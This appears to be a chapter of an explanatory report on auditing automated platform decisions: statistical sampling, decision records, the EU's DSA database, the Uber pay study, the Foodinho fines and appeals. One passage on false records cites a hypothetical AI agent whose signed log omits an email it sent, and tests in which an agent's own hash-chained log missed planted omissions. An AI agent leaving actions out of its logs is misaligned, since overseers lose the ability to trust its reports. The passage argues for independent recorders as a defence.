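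Pinterest uses a more gradual version of this method. Each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, plus a small constant so that no item's chance is zero. Pinterest then divides each selected item's contribution by that chance, which undoes the preference for risky items. In production, rule-breaking items were 6 to 11 times as common in samples drawn this way as in samples drawn by views alone. However, favouring risky items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In one simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the plain score did.

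Financial auditors often sample by value, so that an item's chance of selection is proportional to the money involved. Suppose a freight broker has 9,000 loads worth $1,000 each and 1,000 worth $11,000 each. A sample of 200 would include about 20 of the expensive loads if every load had an equal chance of selection, and about 110 if the sample were drawn by value. Sampling by value suits overcharges but can miss underpayments. If a courier is mistakenly paid nothing for a trip, the trip has a recorded value of zero and can never be selected. The platform could sample by expected fare instead, provided the fare isn't calculated by the software that made the mistake.

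### Acceptance sampling

The company should decide how it will respond to the audit results before it sees them. Factories do this with acceptance sampling. The buyer inspects a fixed number of items from a delivery, known as a lot, and accepts the lot if no more than a set number are defective. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, from the American standards institute's handbook, starts from an acceptable quality level, the defect rate at which a lot should very probably pass. The buyer also sets a lot tolerance, a higher defect rate at which a lot should very probably fail. According to *Attribute Sampling Plans*, plans usually reject 5% of lots at the acceptable quality level and accept 10% at the lot tolerance.

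The example platform might treat each day's decisions as a lot and accept the lot if a sample of 3,000 contains no more than ten errors. About 96% of days would pass if the true error rate were 0.2%, 71% at 0.3%, 35% at 0.4%, and 12% at 0.5%. The platform would therefore detect a large rise in the error rate quickly but may take several days to detect a small one. It would also get about sixteen false alarms a year if the rate stayed at 0.2%.

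When a lot fails in a factory, workers can inspect every item and send back the bad ones. A delivery company can't undo detours that couriers have already ridden, so a failed test has to trigger something else, such as a return to the previous version of the software. Acceptance sampling may work best before launch, when a new version can process old orders without any of its decisions taking effect. Even in factories, according to the American standards body ASTM, the method saves money only if quality is usually good enough for lots to pass.

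One threshold for all decisions would also be unfair to the people with the most at stake. Ten wrongful suspensions a day are only 0.0002% of the platform's decisions, so the company needs a separate threshold for suspensions.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions keep a company from learning whether they were right. If a marketplace suspends a seller for suspected fraud, the seller makes no more sales there, so the company can't see whether those sales would have been fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A court can see whether a defendant it released comes to trial, but not whether one it kept in jail would have come. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in studies of lending, hiring, medical testing and content moderation.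 In logistics, it also affects decisions about stock, because a shop that sells out of umbrellas doesn't learn how many more it could have sold.

Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), who worked at Booking.com, explain in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that when a company like theirs blocks a payment on suspicion of fraud, it never gets proof. Choosing which cases to investigate by suspicion makes this problem worse. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong lessons about what fraud looks like. It recommends selecting claims at random, but giving the more suspicious ones a higher chance of selection.

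Statistics can't fully replace the missing outcomes. When the decision-maker may have known something that the records leave out, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers. An exact answer requires assuming that chance determines which outcomes are visible among cases with the same recorded facts, and that every kind of case has some chance of a visible outcome. A platform that suspends every courier with a fraud score above 0.9 violates the second assumption, because it never sees what those couriers would have done if they had kept working.

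Blind re-review is the cheapest remedy. Other reviewers judge a sample of suspensions without knowing the first verdict, ideally after gathering new evidence by calling the restaurant or asking the courier for a better photograph. The company has to mix in couriers it did not suspend, or the reviewers could infer the first verdict. Re-reviewing 90 suspensions at twenty minutes each costs $1,200, plus the time spent on the added cases. The second verdict is still an opinion, and both reviewers may be wrong if they see the same misleading photograph.

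A company can see real outcomes by making a few random exceptions to its decisions. Tax and colleagues describe a control group in which a company always approves a certain percentage of transactions, and they acknowledge that knowingly letting some fraud through is costly. If the example platform exempted 1% of its suspensions, 90 couriers a month would keep working. About three would be innocent, and the other 87 would cause $34,800 of further fraud at $400 each. With three innocent couriers out of 90, the interval for the share of wrongful suspensions would still be wide, from roughly 0.7% to 9.4%. Given the cost, a company would probably re-review most of its sample and use exceptions mainly to check whether the re-reviewers are right.

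Companies can limit the harm from exceptions by choosing them carefully. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) describes how a lender can favour the kinds of applicants whose outcomes it would otherwise rarely see, although it may still lend to people who are likely to default. A delivery platform could cap the earnings of a courier exempted from suspension or watch the account closely. It should never exempt couriers it suspects of endangering customers, so it would learn nothing about that group. Random exceptions are at least easier to defend than random suspensions, because they let people keep working whom the software would have suspended.

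### What a decision record must hold

An auditor reviewing a courier's suspension six months later depends on what the company recorded at the time. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that a decision record should let a reader explain the decision, see its limits, reproduce it and challenge it. He derives ten questions from these four uses. The table applies the questions to an invented suspension.

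| Question | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Face-matching software, version 7.2: the selfie shows a different person |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | The selfie is dark and the score is close to the limit |
| What material did the decider use? | Both photographs, the score and the time of the selfie |
| Who or what decided? | Reviewer 114 |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Identity rules, version 3: suspend if two features clearly differ; she noted the jaw and the ears |
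| What was the result, where and for how long? | Suspension in all cities from Friday 18:40 to Monday 12:00 |
| What does the result not establish? | That the courier rented out his account |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | No later selfie matches the photograph on file |
| Can someone work it out again? | The score, yes; the reviewer's judgement, no |
| How can the courier challenge it? | By sending a new selfie to a named contact person |

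Such a record would be excessive for most dispatches. Brandes limits it to matters that were open to doubt and considers an ordinary event log enough for the rest. The platform could keep full records for its 300 daily suspensions, and only the inputs, the output and the versions of the model, rules and map for other decisions. Without the map version, if the software sent couriers to a closed bridge yesterday, an auditor who repeats the calculation with today's map will see a sensible detour and miss the error.

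The record should also show who could have stopped the decision. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a bare log shows that an action took place but not whether a person had the authority and time to intervene. To show that, the platform would have to record when the case reached reviewer 114, when the suspension took effect and whether she had permission to refuse it. Janssen has planned an experiment to test whether experts need this extra information but has not reported any results. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined the context and logic of a decision with human overrides, timing and the other details needed to reconstruct it.

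Corrections belong in a new entry that refers to the old one. If a shift manager restores the account on Saturday and the software overwrites "suspended" with "active", auditors can no longer see the mistake or that someone corrected it.

### Complete forms and false records

Companies can check automatically whether a record is complete, but a complete record may still be useless. Brandes found that the five example records supplied with his own format passed every automatic check, although they all gave the same generic instructions for challenging a decision. A real notice that a platform filed under EU law contained only "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Brandes also changed one of his test records to falsely report a unanimous decision, and it still passed every check. Only a comparison with a log kept by someone else would have exposed the false report.

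Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

Digital signatures and hash chains, in which each log entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, can make later changes to a log visible, but they can't reveal a decision that was never logged. Zhao gives the invented example of an AI agent whose signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four. In an experiment that Zhao cites, a hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software detected none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, whereas a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

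Zhao recommends that a second recorder, outside the control of the people who run the agent, log every important kind of action. One confirmed violation is enough to disprove a claim that every action followed the rules, but proving the claim requires evidence that no action is missing from the records. If the evidence is incomplete, the auditor should report that she can't decide and name the missing record.

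Restaurants record what they hand over to couriers, and banks record the payments couriers receive. The auditor should compare these outside records with the delivery platform's log before drawing her 3,000 cases, because a random sample from the log can't include a trip that the log left out.

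## Audits by regulators, researchers and workers

In an outside audit, people who don't work for the company check its decisions. What the audit can achieve depends on who performs it, what they can see and who receives the result. If a platform's analyst finds 40 suspensions that broke the rules and reports them to a manager, the manager may ignore the report. A regulator with the same finding can impose a fine, a researcher can publish it, and a union can raise it in pay negotiations. But the analyst can open every file, while an outsider may see only what the company publishes or what its app shows couriers.

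### What platforms must disclose in the EU

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a marketplace that removes a shop's listing for a child seat must send the shop a statement of reasons and file a copy in a public database. According to the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the platform first registers through its national regulator and practises in a test environment. It can then fill in a web form or have its software send up to 100 statements at a time. If no confirmation comes back, the statement isn't in the database and the platform has to send it again.

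Each statement gives the facts behind the decision, a category such as "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products", and the type of restriction, which may affect content, payments or an account. One field records whether software detected the content, and another whether software made the decision fully, partially or not at all. The second field can't show whether a person's part in the decision was meaningful, so a platform whose reviewers click "approve" after five seconds could presumably enter "partially".

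According to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, 367 active platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements in the latest 180-day period, or about 21 million a day. Of the decisions, 43% were fully automated. A few marketplaces account for most of the volume. *EU · DSA Transparency Database*, a dashboard summarising the statements, shows hundreds of millions of product removals a month by Google Shopping. The 43% therefore depends heavily on how a few companies fill in one field. *Trading nuance for scale?* covered 439 million statements from eight very large platforms and found that the platforms enforced the vast majority of their decisions automatically.

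The database leaves out the restricted content for privacy reasons, so an auditor can't see the photograph of the child seat. She has to rely mainly on the category, and the categories overlap. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that "other violation of provider's terms and conditions" includes goods that a platform doesn't permit. A marketplace could truthfully file the child seat under that heading or under unsafe products, so two marketplaces that removed the same listings could report very different numbers of unsafe products.

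### Comparing the database with platforms' own reports

The largest platforms must also publish reports with totals of their moderation decisions, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. Researchers can add up the statements in the database to check whether they match the reported totals. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two for eight social networks in the second half of 2025, using 630 million statements. The table shows some of the results for decisions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms.

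| Platform | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

The two sources gave nearly the same total for YouTube's advertisements, 49.0 and 48.3 million, but very different shares of automated decisions. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports, yet marked no statements as fully automated. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early comparison of the two sources, had already found this contradiction. According to its statements, X made practically all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues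 consider implausible.

Some platforms also filed their statements late, although the DSA requires platforms to submit them without undue delay. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days, and its median delay over the half-year was 31 days. TikTok's was nearly 18 days. If a faulty update made a marketplace wrongly remove 3,000 shops' listings in one morning, a regulator monitoring the database might not learn of it for weeks.

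The accuracy figures in the reports can also be misleading. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, meaning it found only 0.15% of the content that broke the rules. Both figures can be true when violations are rare. On the example platform, where 0.2% of decisions are wrong, a screen that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

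Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, compared the number of Instagram account terminations in the database with the number in Instagram's report. For one reporting period, the database contained 12.6 million terminations and the report 18.0 million. For the next, the database contained 23.7 million and the report 18.5 million. Because the discrepancy changed direction, an auditor could not correct for it as they could for a constant undercount.

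### Looking for changes around an election

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to study whether eight social networks changed their moderation around the European elections of June 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements from March to October. For each platform they tracked the daily number of decisions and the time between a post's publication and the decision about it, then looked for abrupt shifts. They also compared the statements behind the largest peaks with those from ordinary days.

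The researchers found no marked change that they could link to the elections, with one exception. On 11 September, LinkedIn acted against a large number of comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after users had posted them. The researchers could link this to the elections because LinkedIn had used the specific category for them. TikTok's peak on 10 May came from a mass suspension of accounts, but its statements were too vague to show the reason.

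The platforms claimed in their own risk assessments that they took special measures for the elections. The study doesn't refute this, because a platform that hires more monitors or prevents harmful posts from appearing may not file any extra statements, but it doesn't confirm that they did anything either. The data also contained obvious errors. On 10 May, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements in which it reported moderating content before the content was published. These made up about 0.1% of the day's total, but they could badly distort a search for unusually fast decisions.

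### What self-reported records can't prove

A platform writes both its statements of reasons and its transparency report, so even perfect agreement between them would not show that either is accurate. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger check, in which regulators or approved researchers would obtain the platform's records of moderated content, work out which statements it should have filed and compare them with the ones it did file. Article 40 of the DSA lets them request such data from very large platforms, but researchers have met strict conditions and slow, vague replies. Even with full access, someone would still have to inspect a removed product, such as a child seat, to judge whether the marketplace was right to remove it.

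Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, by auditors with access to the company. The auditors test whether the platform meets its duties under the DSA, including the duty to assess and reduce the wider risks it creates. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the accounting firm Ernst & Young found in 2024 that Meta's moderation systems and safeguards were largely adequate. It also found that Instagram's logging did not match its moderation, which made it hard to confirm that the statements were complete. Auditors can therefore approve a company's procedures without establishing how many decisions are missing from its records.

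### Test accounts, scraping and donated data

Outsiders can also audit a company without its consent by running experiments with test accounts. For example, they can set up pairs of accounts and randomly choose one in each pair to order rides every day for a month. Both accounts then request the same ride from the same corner at the same moment. If the frequent customer's account keeps getting higher prices over several hundred such pairs, its order history is the cause. The experiment would not show how much the driver earns, and it is much harder to run with courier accounts because someone has to prove their identity and deliver the food.

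Scraping means using a program to collect what a website shows to everyone. It could show that the child-seat listing disappeared on Tuesday and came back on Friday, lower in the search results. It couldn't show why, since the shop may have withdrawn the listing itself. Comparing many listings over time gives better evidence of a cause. If thousands of listings for child products vanish on the day a marketplace changes its rules, while listings for garden tools stay up, the new rules are probably the reason.

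Donated data are records that platform users choose to share. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) mentions two American examples. The FairFare project pools drivers' records to estimate how much of each fare Uber keeps, and the Shipt Calculator lets workers track and share what they earn. Such records show what workers were actually paid, but drivers who feel cheated may be more willing to contribute. Researchers can better identify causes by using events that drivers don't control. Binns and colleagues also cite a 2018 analysis in which Brodeur and Nield used changes in the weather to show that dynamic pricing can reduce drivers' income.

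### The Uber pay study

Binns and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, obtained better data for their own study from Uber drivers. In Britain and the EU, people have a legal right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, requested this data from Uber on behalf of British drivers, and 258 drivers volunteered theirs, which covered 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

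Each driver's data typically arrived as 40 to 45 files, and the researchers had to work out what many of the fields meant. They checked their interpretation with drivers and organisers, and 15 drivers helped them decide what to measure. Because hourly pay depends on what counts as working time, the researchers calculated it under two definitions. Uber counts only the time a driver spends driving to passengers or carrying them, while the definition that Britain's Supreme Court upheld in 2021 also includes waiting time. A driver who earns £120 during eight hours logged in to the app, but spends only six of those hours driving to passengers or carrying them, earns £20 an hour by Uber's definition and £15 by the court's.

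Uber used to base fares on distance and time and keep a fixed percentage, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, under which the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. In the following year Uber's median cut rose, and on some trips it reached 50%. Most drivers earned less per hour after inflation, even by Uber's definition of working time. They also spent more time waiting, and it became harder to predict what a trip would pay. According to the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers*, Uber also took a larger percentage of more expensive fares.

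When the press reported earlier that Uber sometimes kept as much as 47% of a fare, a spokesman said the company's share was not that high when averaged over a week and had been stable for many years. A stable weekly average is compatible with very high cuts on single trips, but it is hard to reconcile with the rise in the median that the study found. Uber could still argue that volunteers recruited through a campaigning organisation don't represent its drivers. Since December 2024 it has shown drivers a weekly average of its cut, but not its cut of each trip.

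The study is strong evidence of what happened to these 258 drivers but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing caused all of it, because the number of drivers and the demand for rides may have changed at the same time. Such changes could easily affect waiting times, but they are a less convincing explanation for Uber's larger cut, which the company sets itself. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, calls the study the most comprehensive evidence on dynamic pay in the UK, so the results have reached people who can use them in bargaining and politics.

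### The Foodinho decision

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery service there, €5 million. MLex's *Foodinho faces EUR5 million Italian GDPR fine* (2024) reports that the company had illegally processed the data of more than 35,000 riders. Until August 2023 the app tracked riders' locations even when they had closed it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* records that the decision also cites the GDPR's safeguards for people subject to automated decisions.

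Activists had already discovered one of the problems by analysing the app's network traffic, which showed that it passed information on riders' movements to undisclosed third parties. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* reports that the authority's investigation confirmed this. The activists needed only the app and technical skill to find the leak, while the authority could question and punish the company.

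According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), the authority also ordered Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of customer ratings. It banned the company from using facial recognition to verify riders' identity, though accounts differ on whether Foodinho had been doing so. QuotidianoPiù (2024) describes a ban on further processing, whereas Kennedy and Perala (2024), in *Finding GDPR Violations, Italian Regulator Preemptively Prohibits Firm's Use of Facial Recognition*, saw no indication that Foodinho had used the technology. They reported on 25 November that Foodinho had not yet responded to the decision.

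This was the company's second fine. Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021) describes the first, of €2.6 million, which came with an order to check that the software for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate. Two years later, the app was still tracking riders outside their working hours, so one investigation was not enough to make the company comply with data protection law.

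### Finding a pay rule that underpays 1% of trips

Suppose the platform's outdated map doesn't show that the bridge is closed, and as a result the software underpays couriers by thirty cents on 1% of trips. The DSA's database wouldn't reveal the error, because underpayment isn't a restriction, so the platform files no statement about it. An Article 37 audit would probably miss it too, since the DSA doesn't regulate couriers' pay.

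Testers working as couriers would soon encounter the bridge. In 300 random trips, they would have a 95% chance of making at least one that the error affects, but they might not notice anything wrong. If pay for similar trips has a standard deviation *σ* of $2, detecting a shortfall *d* of thirty cents with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

*n* = (2.8*σ*/*d*)² ≈ 350

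affected trips, even if the testers know the normal average exactly. At 1% of all trips, that means about 35,000 deliveries. Testers who already suspected the bridge could ride the detour once with a bicycle computer and compare the distance with the one on the payslip.

A collection as large as the Oxford study's would contain about 15,000 affected trips, which is more than enough. But average pay across all trips would fall by only 0.3 cents, so the researchers would have to compare trips by location. If they compared 1,000 locations, chance alone would make about 50 look suspicious at the 5% level. They would then have to test those 50 on new trips.

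Data from the company may also contain the company's mistake. If the recorded trip distances come from the outdated map, the pay will match them perfectly, and the researchers would need location records from couriers' phones to see the detour. They could also miss the problem if it affected only a few people. If the software underpaid 1% of couriers on every trip, a random group of 258 would have a 7% chance of including none of them, and the chance might be much higher for volunteers from a single city.

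Workers' data therefore offer the best chance of discovering the underpayment, if they include an independent record of the route. A regulator with inspection powers could then demand the map, the pay rule and the records of all trips, and calculate what the platform owes. The regulator could in principle find the error without help, but it would need a reason to examine that rule among the thousands of things it could investigate.

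### Objections to outside audits

Companies object that audits expose trade secrets. The Amsterdam judges who ruled on Uber did not accept this as a reason to withhold the information drivers need to understand a decision. Many audits can be done without access to trade secrets. The Oxford researchers, for example, measured what happened to drivers' pay without seeing Uber's formula. A regulator can also examine a formula without publishing it.

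The concern that people will exploit an audit's findings is more serious for fraud checks than for pay. If auditors published the exact score at which face-matching software rejects a selfie, someone renting a courier's account could keep trying photographs until one passed. A driver who learns how Uber divides a fare might decline badly paid trips, but that isn't fraud, even if Uber dislikes it. Companies can also manipulate audits, for instance by recognising test accounts and giving them better prices. That would be harder if the audit used records of past trips, because the company paid for those trips before it knew anyone would ask for the data.

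Privacy limits what outsiders can see, but the Uber study used a practical compromise. Software on a dedicated laptop in Worker Info Exchange's office processed the raw files, and only one senior employee had access to it. The university researchers received data without names and with a code in place of each driver's number, though Worker Info Exchange could still identify a driver if necessary. The DSA's database needs stricter privacy protection because anyone can download it. Privacy is therefore a better reason to restrict access to detailed records than to refuse audits.

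Auditors paid by the company they audit have a conflict of interest. Article 37 forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a firm that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. But paid auditors can inspect internal systems that volunteers never see, and Ernst & Young did criticise Instagram's records. Outsiders can also check part of the auditors' work, as Sekwenz and colleagues did when they compared figures that anyone can download. Having a regulator choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company would reduce the conflict further.

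Freight customers and suppliers can't use most of these methods. The right to a copy of one's data belongs to individuals, so a furniture company can't use it to find out how a broker's software arrived at a quote. The DSA's database covers neither freight quotes nor stock orders. The furniture company could still run a small test by requesting quotes for identical loads from two accounts. A supplier that suspects a mistake in a retailer's ordering software can compare the orders with its own delivery records.

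## Complaints, appeals and who answers for errors

Appeals let the person harmed by a decision, rather than an auditor, choose which case is examined. That person often knows something that the software's records don't show. A courier may know that he took the verification selfie himself, under a broken street lamp, and a shop owner may have the safety certificate for a child seat. Appeals therefore take little effort as a form of oversight, because nobody has to search five million decisions to find the error. But an appeal corrects an error only if the affected person finds out about the decision, thinks it worth contesting and reaches somebody who can change it.

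### From notice to repair

Suppose a marketplace removes a shop's listing for a child seat because its image-matching software mistakes the seat for a recalled model. The owner has to learn of the removal before she can complain. The DSA, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the marketplace to send her a statement of reasons no later than the day a restriction takes effect, even if it only moves the listing down the search results. The law makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", roughly spam. If the software wrongly classes a shop with 800 similar listings as a spammer, the marketplace may send no notice, leaving the owner to discover the mistake from falling sales.

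She also needs a reason she can answer. If she is told "the photograph resembles a seat recalled in March" rather than "unsafe product", she knows to send the certificate, and the complaint form has to let her attach it. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, doesn't let users explain their appeals properly or support them with evidence. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that Meta denies breaking the law, and CADE's *EU Commission finds Meta and TikTok may have breached transparency rules* notes that the finding is not a final decision.

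The review fails if the marketplace runs the same software on the same photograph, or if the reviewer sees only the information the software used. Even a successful appeal doesn't bring back the lost sales. The DSA lets users claim compensation if a platform breaks its duties under the Act, but an honest mistake about a child seat may not be a breach.

If the reviewer then closes the case, the software will remove the same seat from another shop tomorrow. She should report the error to the engineers, who can correct the software and restore every listing it wrongly removed, including those of shops that never complained. This step is easy to skip because the person who complained is already satisfied.

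### Articles 20 and 21

Article 20 of the DSA gives people at least six months to complain to a platform about a restriction on their content or account, online and free of charge. Someone who reported content that the platform left up can complain too. If the complaint contains sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must send a reasoned answer in either case. Small companies are generally exempt. After a warning, a platform must temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones.

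The article covers decisions about information that users provide, so it fits the child-seat listing better than the courier's suspension. The courier has a stronger claim under the Platform Work Directive, which gives a right to a review within two weeks.

Article 21 lets the shop owner take her dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. She can choose the body, and the wording doesn't require her to complain to the marketplace first. She pays at most a nominal fee. If she wins, the marketplace pays the body's fees and her reasonable expenses. If she loses, she doesn't have to cover the marketplace's costs unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Both sides must engage with the body in good faith, but its decision isn't binding, and the owner can still go to court.

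### Does every complaint need a human?

Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. Lawyers disagree about whether this requires a person to look at each complaint.

The wording gives some support to that view. The paragraph is about the decisions that platforms send to complainants. If software alone rejects the shop's complaint, that decision is fully automated, even if an expert examines a sample of rejections a month later. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament (Arimont, 2026), treats the paragraph as a ban on deciding complaints by automated means alone. There is also a practical argument, because a complaint often contains an explanation that the software did not have when it made the decision. Wrong decisions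 are also far more common among complaints than among decisions in general, so a reviewer can correct more of them in the same time.

Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend the opposite reading in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They point out that a DSA recital says complaint-handling *systems* must be subject to human review, not each complaint. Vargas Penagos (2025), in *Platforms on the hook?*, also thinks Article 20(6) leaves room for many arrangements. He contrasts the DSA with the EU's Copyright Directive, under which decisions to remove uploaded content "shall be subject to human review". Lawmakers could have used the same phrase in the DSA if they had wanted human review of every complaint.

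Griffin and Stallman also doubt that having a person glance at each complaint would help much. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and they expect overworked moderators to approve whatever the software has decided. They would prefer a smaller group of well-paid experts who examine representative samples of decisions and feed corrections back into the software, since one correction could prevent thousands of errors.

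Their point about volume is weaker for appeals than for moderation as a whole. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in about two years, or roughly 226,000 a day. If each appeal took two minutes, the platforms together would need about 1,300 full-time reviewers. At twenty minutes, they would need about 13,000, fewer than the 15,000 moderators Griffin and Stallman say Facebook alone has worldwide. Platforms would also need staff for many languages, and users would appeal more if it were easier, but staffing on this scale is not unreasonable. Rubber-stamping is a more serious risk, since a reviewer with two minutes may not even open the safety certificate.

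The two readings lead to much the same result for the most serious decisions. Griffin and Stallman think that people who lose their whole account should be able to talk to a human representative, with narrow exceptions such as spam, so the disagreement is mostly about single posts and listings. For these, a marketplace could let software grant obvious appeals at once and have a person examine every appeal that the software would refuse. A strict reading of Article 20(6) might forbid even that, but sellers whose listings are restored are unlikely to object.

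### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users appealed 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed almost 50 million (30%) of them. A document in the Danish parliament's files reports a similar rate for Meta and TikTok, which overturned almost 35% of the more than 16 million removals that users challenged in the second half of 2024. Both rates cover only appealed decisions, so they don't show that platforms get about a third of all their decisions wrong.

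Imagine a platform that suspends 100,000 accounts. Users appeal 2,000 of the suspensions, and the platform reverses 600. That is 30% of the appeals but only 0.6% of the suspensions. Neither percentage is the error rate, because nobody has checked the 98,000 suspensions that users didn't contest. If only wrongly suspended users win their appeals, the number of reversals is

*R* = *W* × *a* × *r*,

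where *W* is the number of wrong suspensions, *a* the share of wrongly suspended users who appeal and *r* the share of their appeals that reviewers grant. If 60% of them appeal and reviewers recognise every mistake, 600 reversals imply 1,000 wrong suspensions. If 10% appeal and reviewers recognise 80% of the mistakes, the same 600 reversals imply 7,500.

The reversal rate can also change while the software stays the same. If the platform hides its complaint form, perhaps only people with excellent evidence will persist, and the rate rises. If it tells reviewers to refuse doubtful appeals, the rate falls and the software appears to have improved. To estimate the errors that appeals miss, the platform has to sample suspensions that nobody appealed. If it re-examined 300 of them and found nine wrong, it could expect about 2,900 errors among the 98,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly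 1,350 to 5,500.

Figures from out-of-court bodies are more independent, but they cover even less typical cases. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles complaints about social networks, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). About 12,400 of them fell within its remit.

| What the user contested | Eligible disputes | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
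|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | Over 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Removed content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content that stayed up | Nearly 5,000 | Over 2,100 | 63% |

Overall, the body disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could examine the content. It decided another 7,378 cases for the user by default because the platform didn't supply the content. Counting those as reversals would raise the rate to 88%. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* reports an earlier figure of over three-quarters of 1,500 disputes, which also combines the two kinds of decision.

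In suspension cases, a default decision may be worth little. The body asks for the last post that led to the suspension, but platforms sometimes reply that they can't find it or send only the text of the user's profile. The user then wins without anyone checking whether the suspension was right, and the platform can ignore the result. The 35% also comes from the few cases in which the platform did send the content, so both users and platforms influenced which cases were counted.

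*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares reports from five dispute settlement bodies. Two of its authors work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those with a substantive legal review. It had to turn away 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received. The final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta.

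A falling success rate is just as hard to interpret. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested the process for *Rights without reach* (2025). Between April 2024 and July 2025 it reported 301 illegal posts and filed 134 internal complaints when it disagreed with how platforms had responded, according to its German-language summary. Arimont cites HateAid's finding that 24% of complaints succeeded in 2024 and only 7.2% in 2025. The sample is small, and the fall has more than one possible explanation. The platforms may have become less willing to admit mistakes, or they may have removed more of the obvious cases at the first request, leaving only the harder ones to complain about.

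### The people who never appeal

Appeals can leave out honest people and include persistent cheats. A courier who loses his account may sign up with a competitor the next day instead of appealing. Another may not know that he can appeal, or may avoid any contact with officials because he worries about his residence permit. Language is also an obstacle, since Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in seven languages, but not in Romanian or Greek. A large seller may not bother to fight for a listing that earns €40 a month, while someone who rents out fifty courier accounts has good reason to contest every suspension, using the same letter each time.

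Workers don't appeal other errors because they don't know about them. The platform doesn't tell a courier that the outdated map took thirty cents off their pay, or that the software offered a well-paid trip to somebody else. The complaint right in Article 20 also doesn't cover fares or job offers.

Couriers could spot some of these errors if they had better information. If the platform showed the distance used to calculate each payment, a courier who had ridden 3.4 kilometres could object to being paid for 2.1. She could not check her offers this way, because she would need to see what the software offered everyone else nearby and why. A lack of complaints about dispatch is therefore almost no evidence that dispatch is fair, so the platform has to audit it.

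### Answerability, liability and remedy

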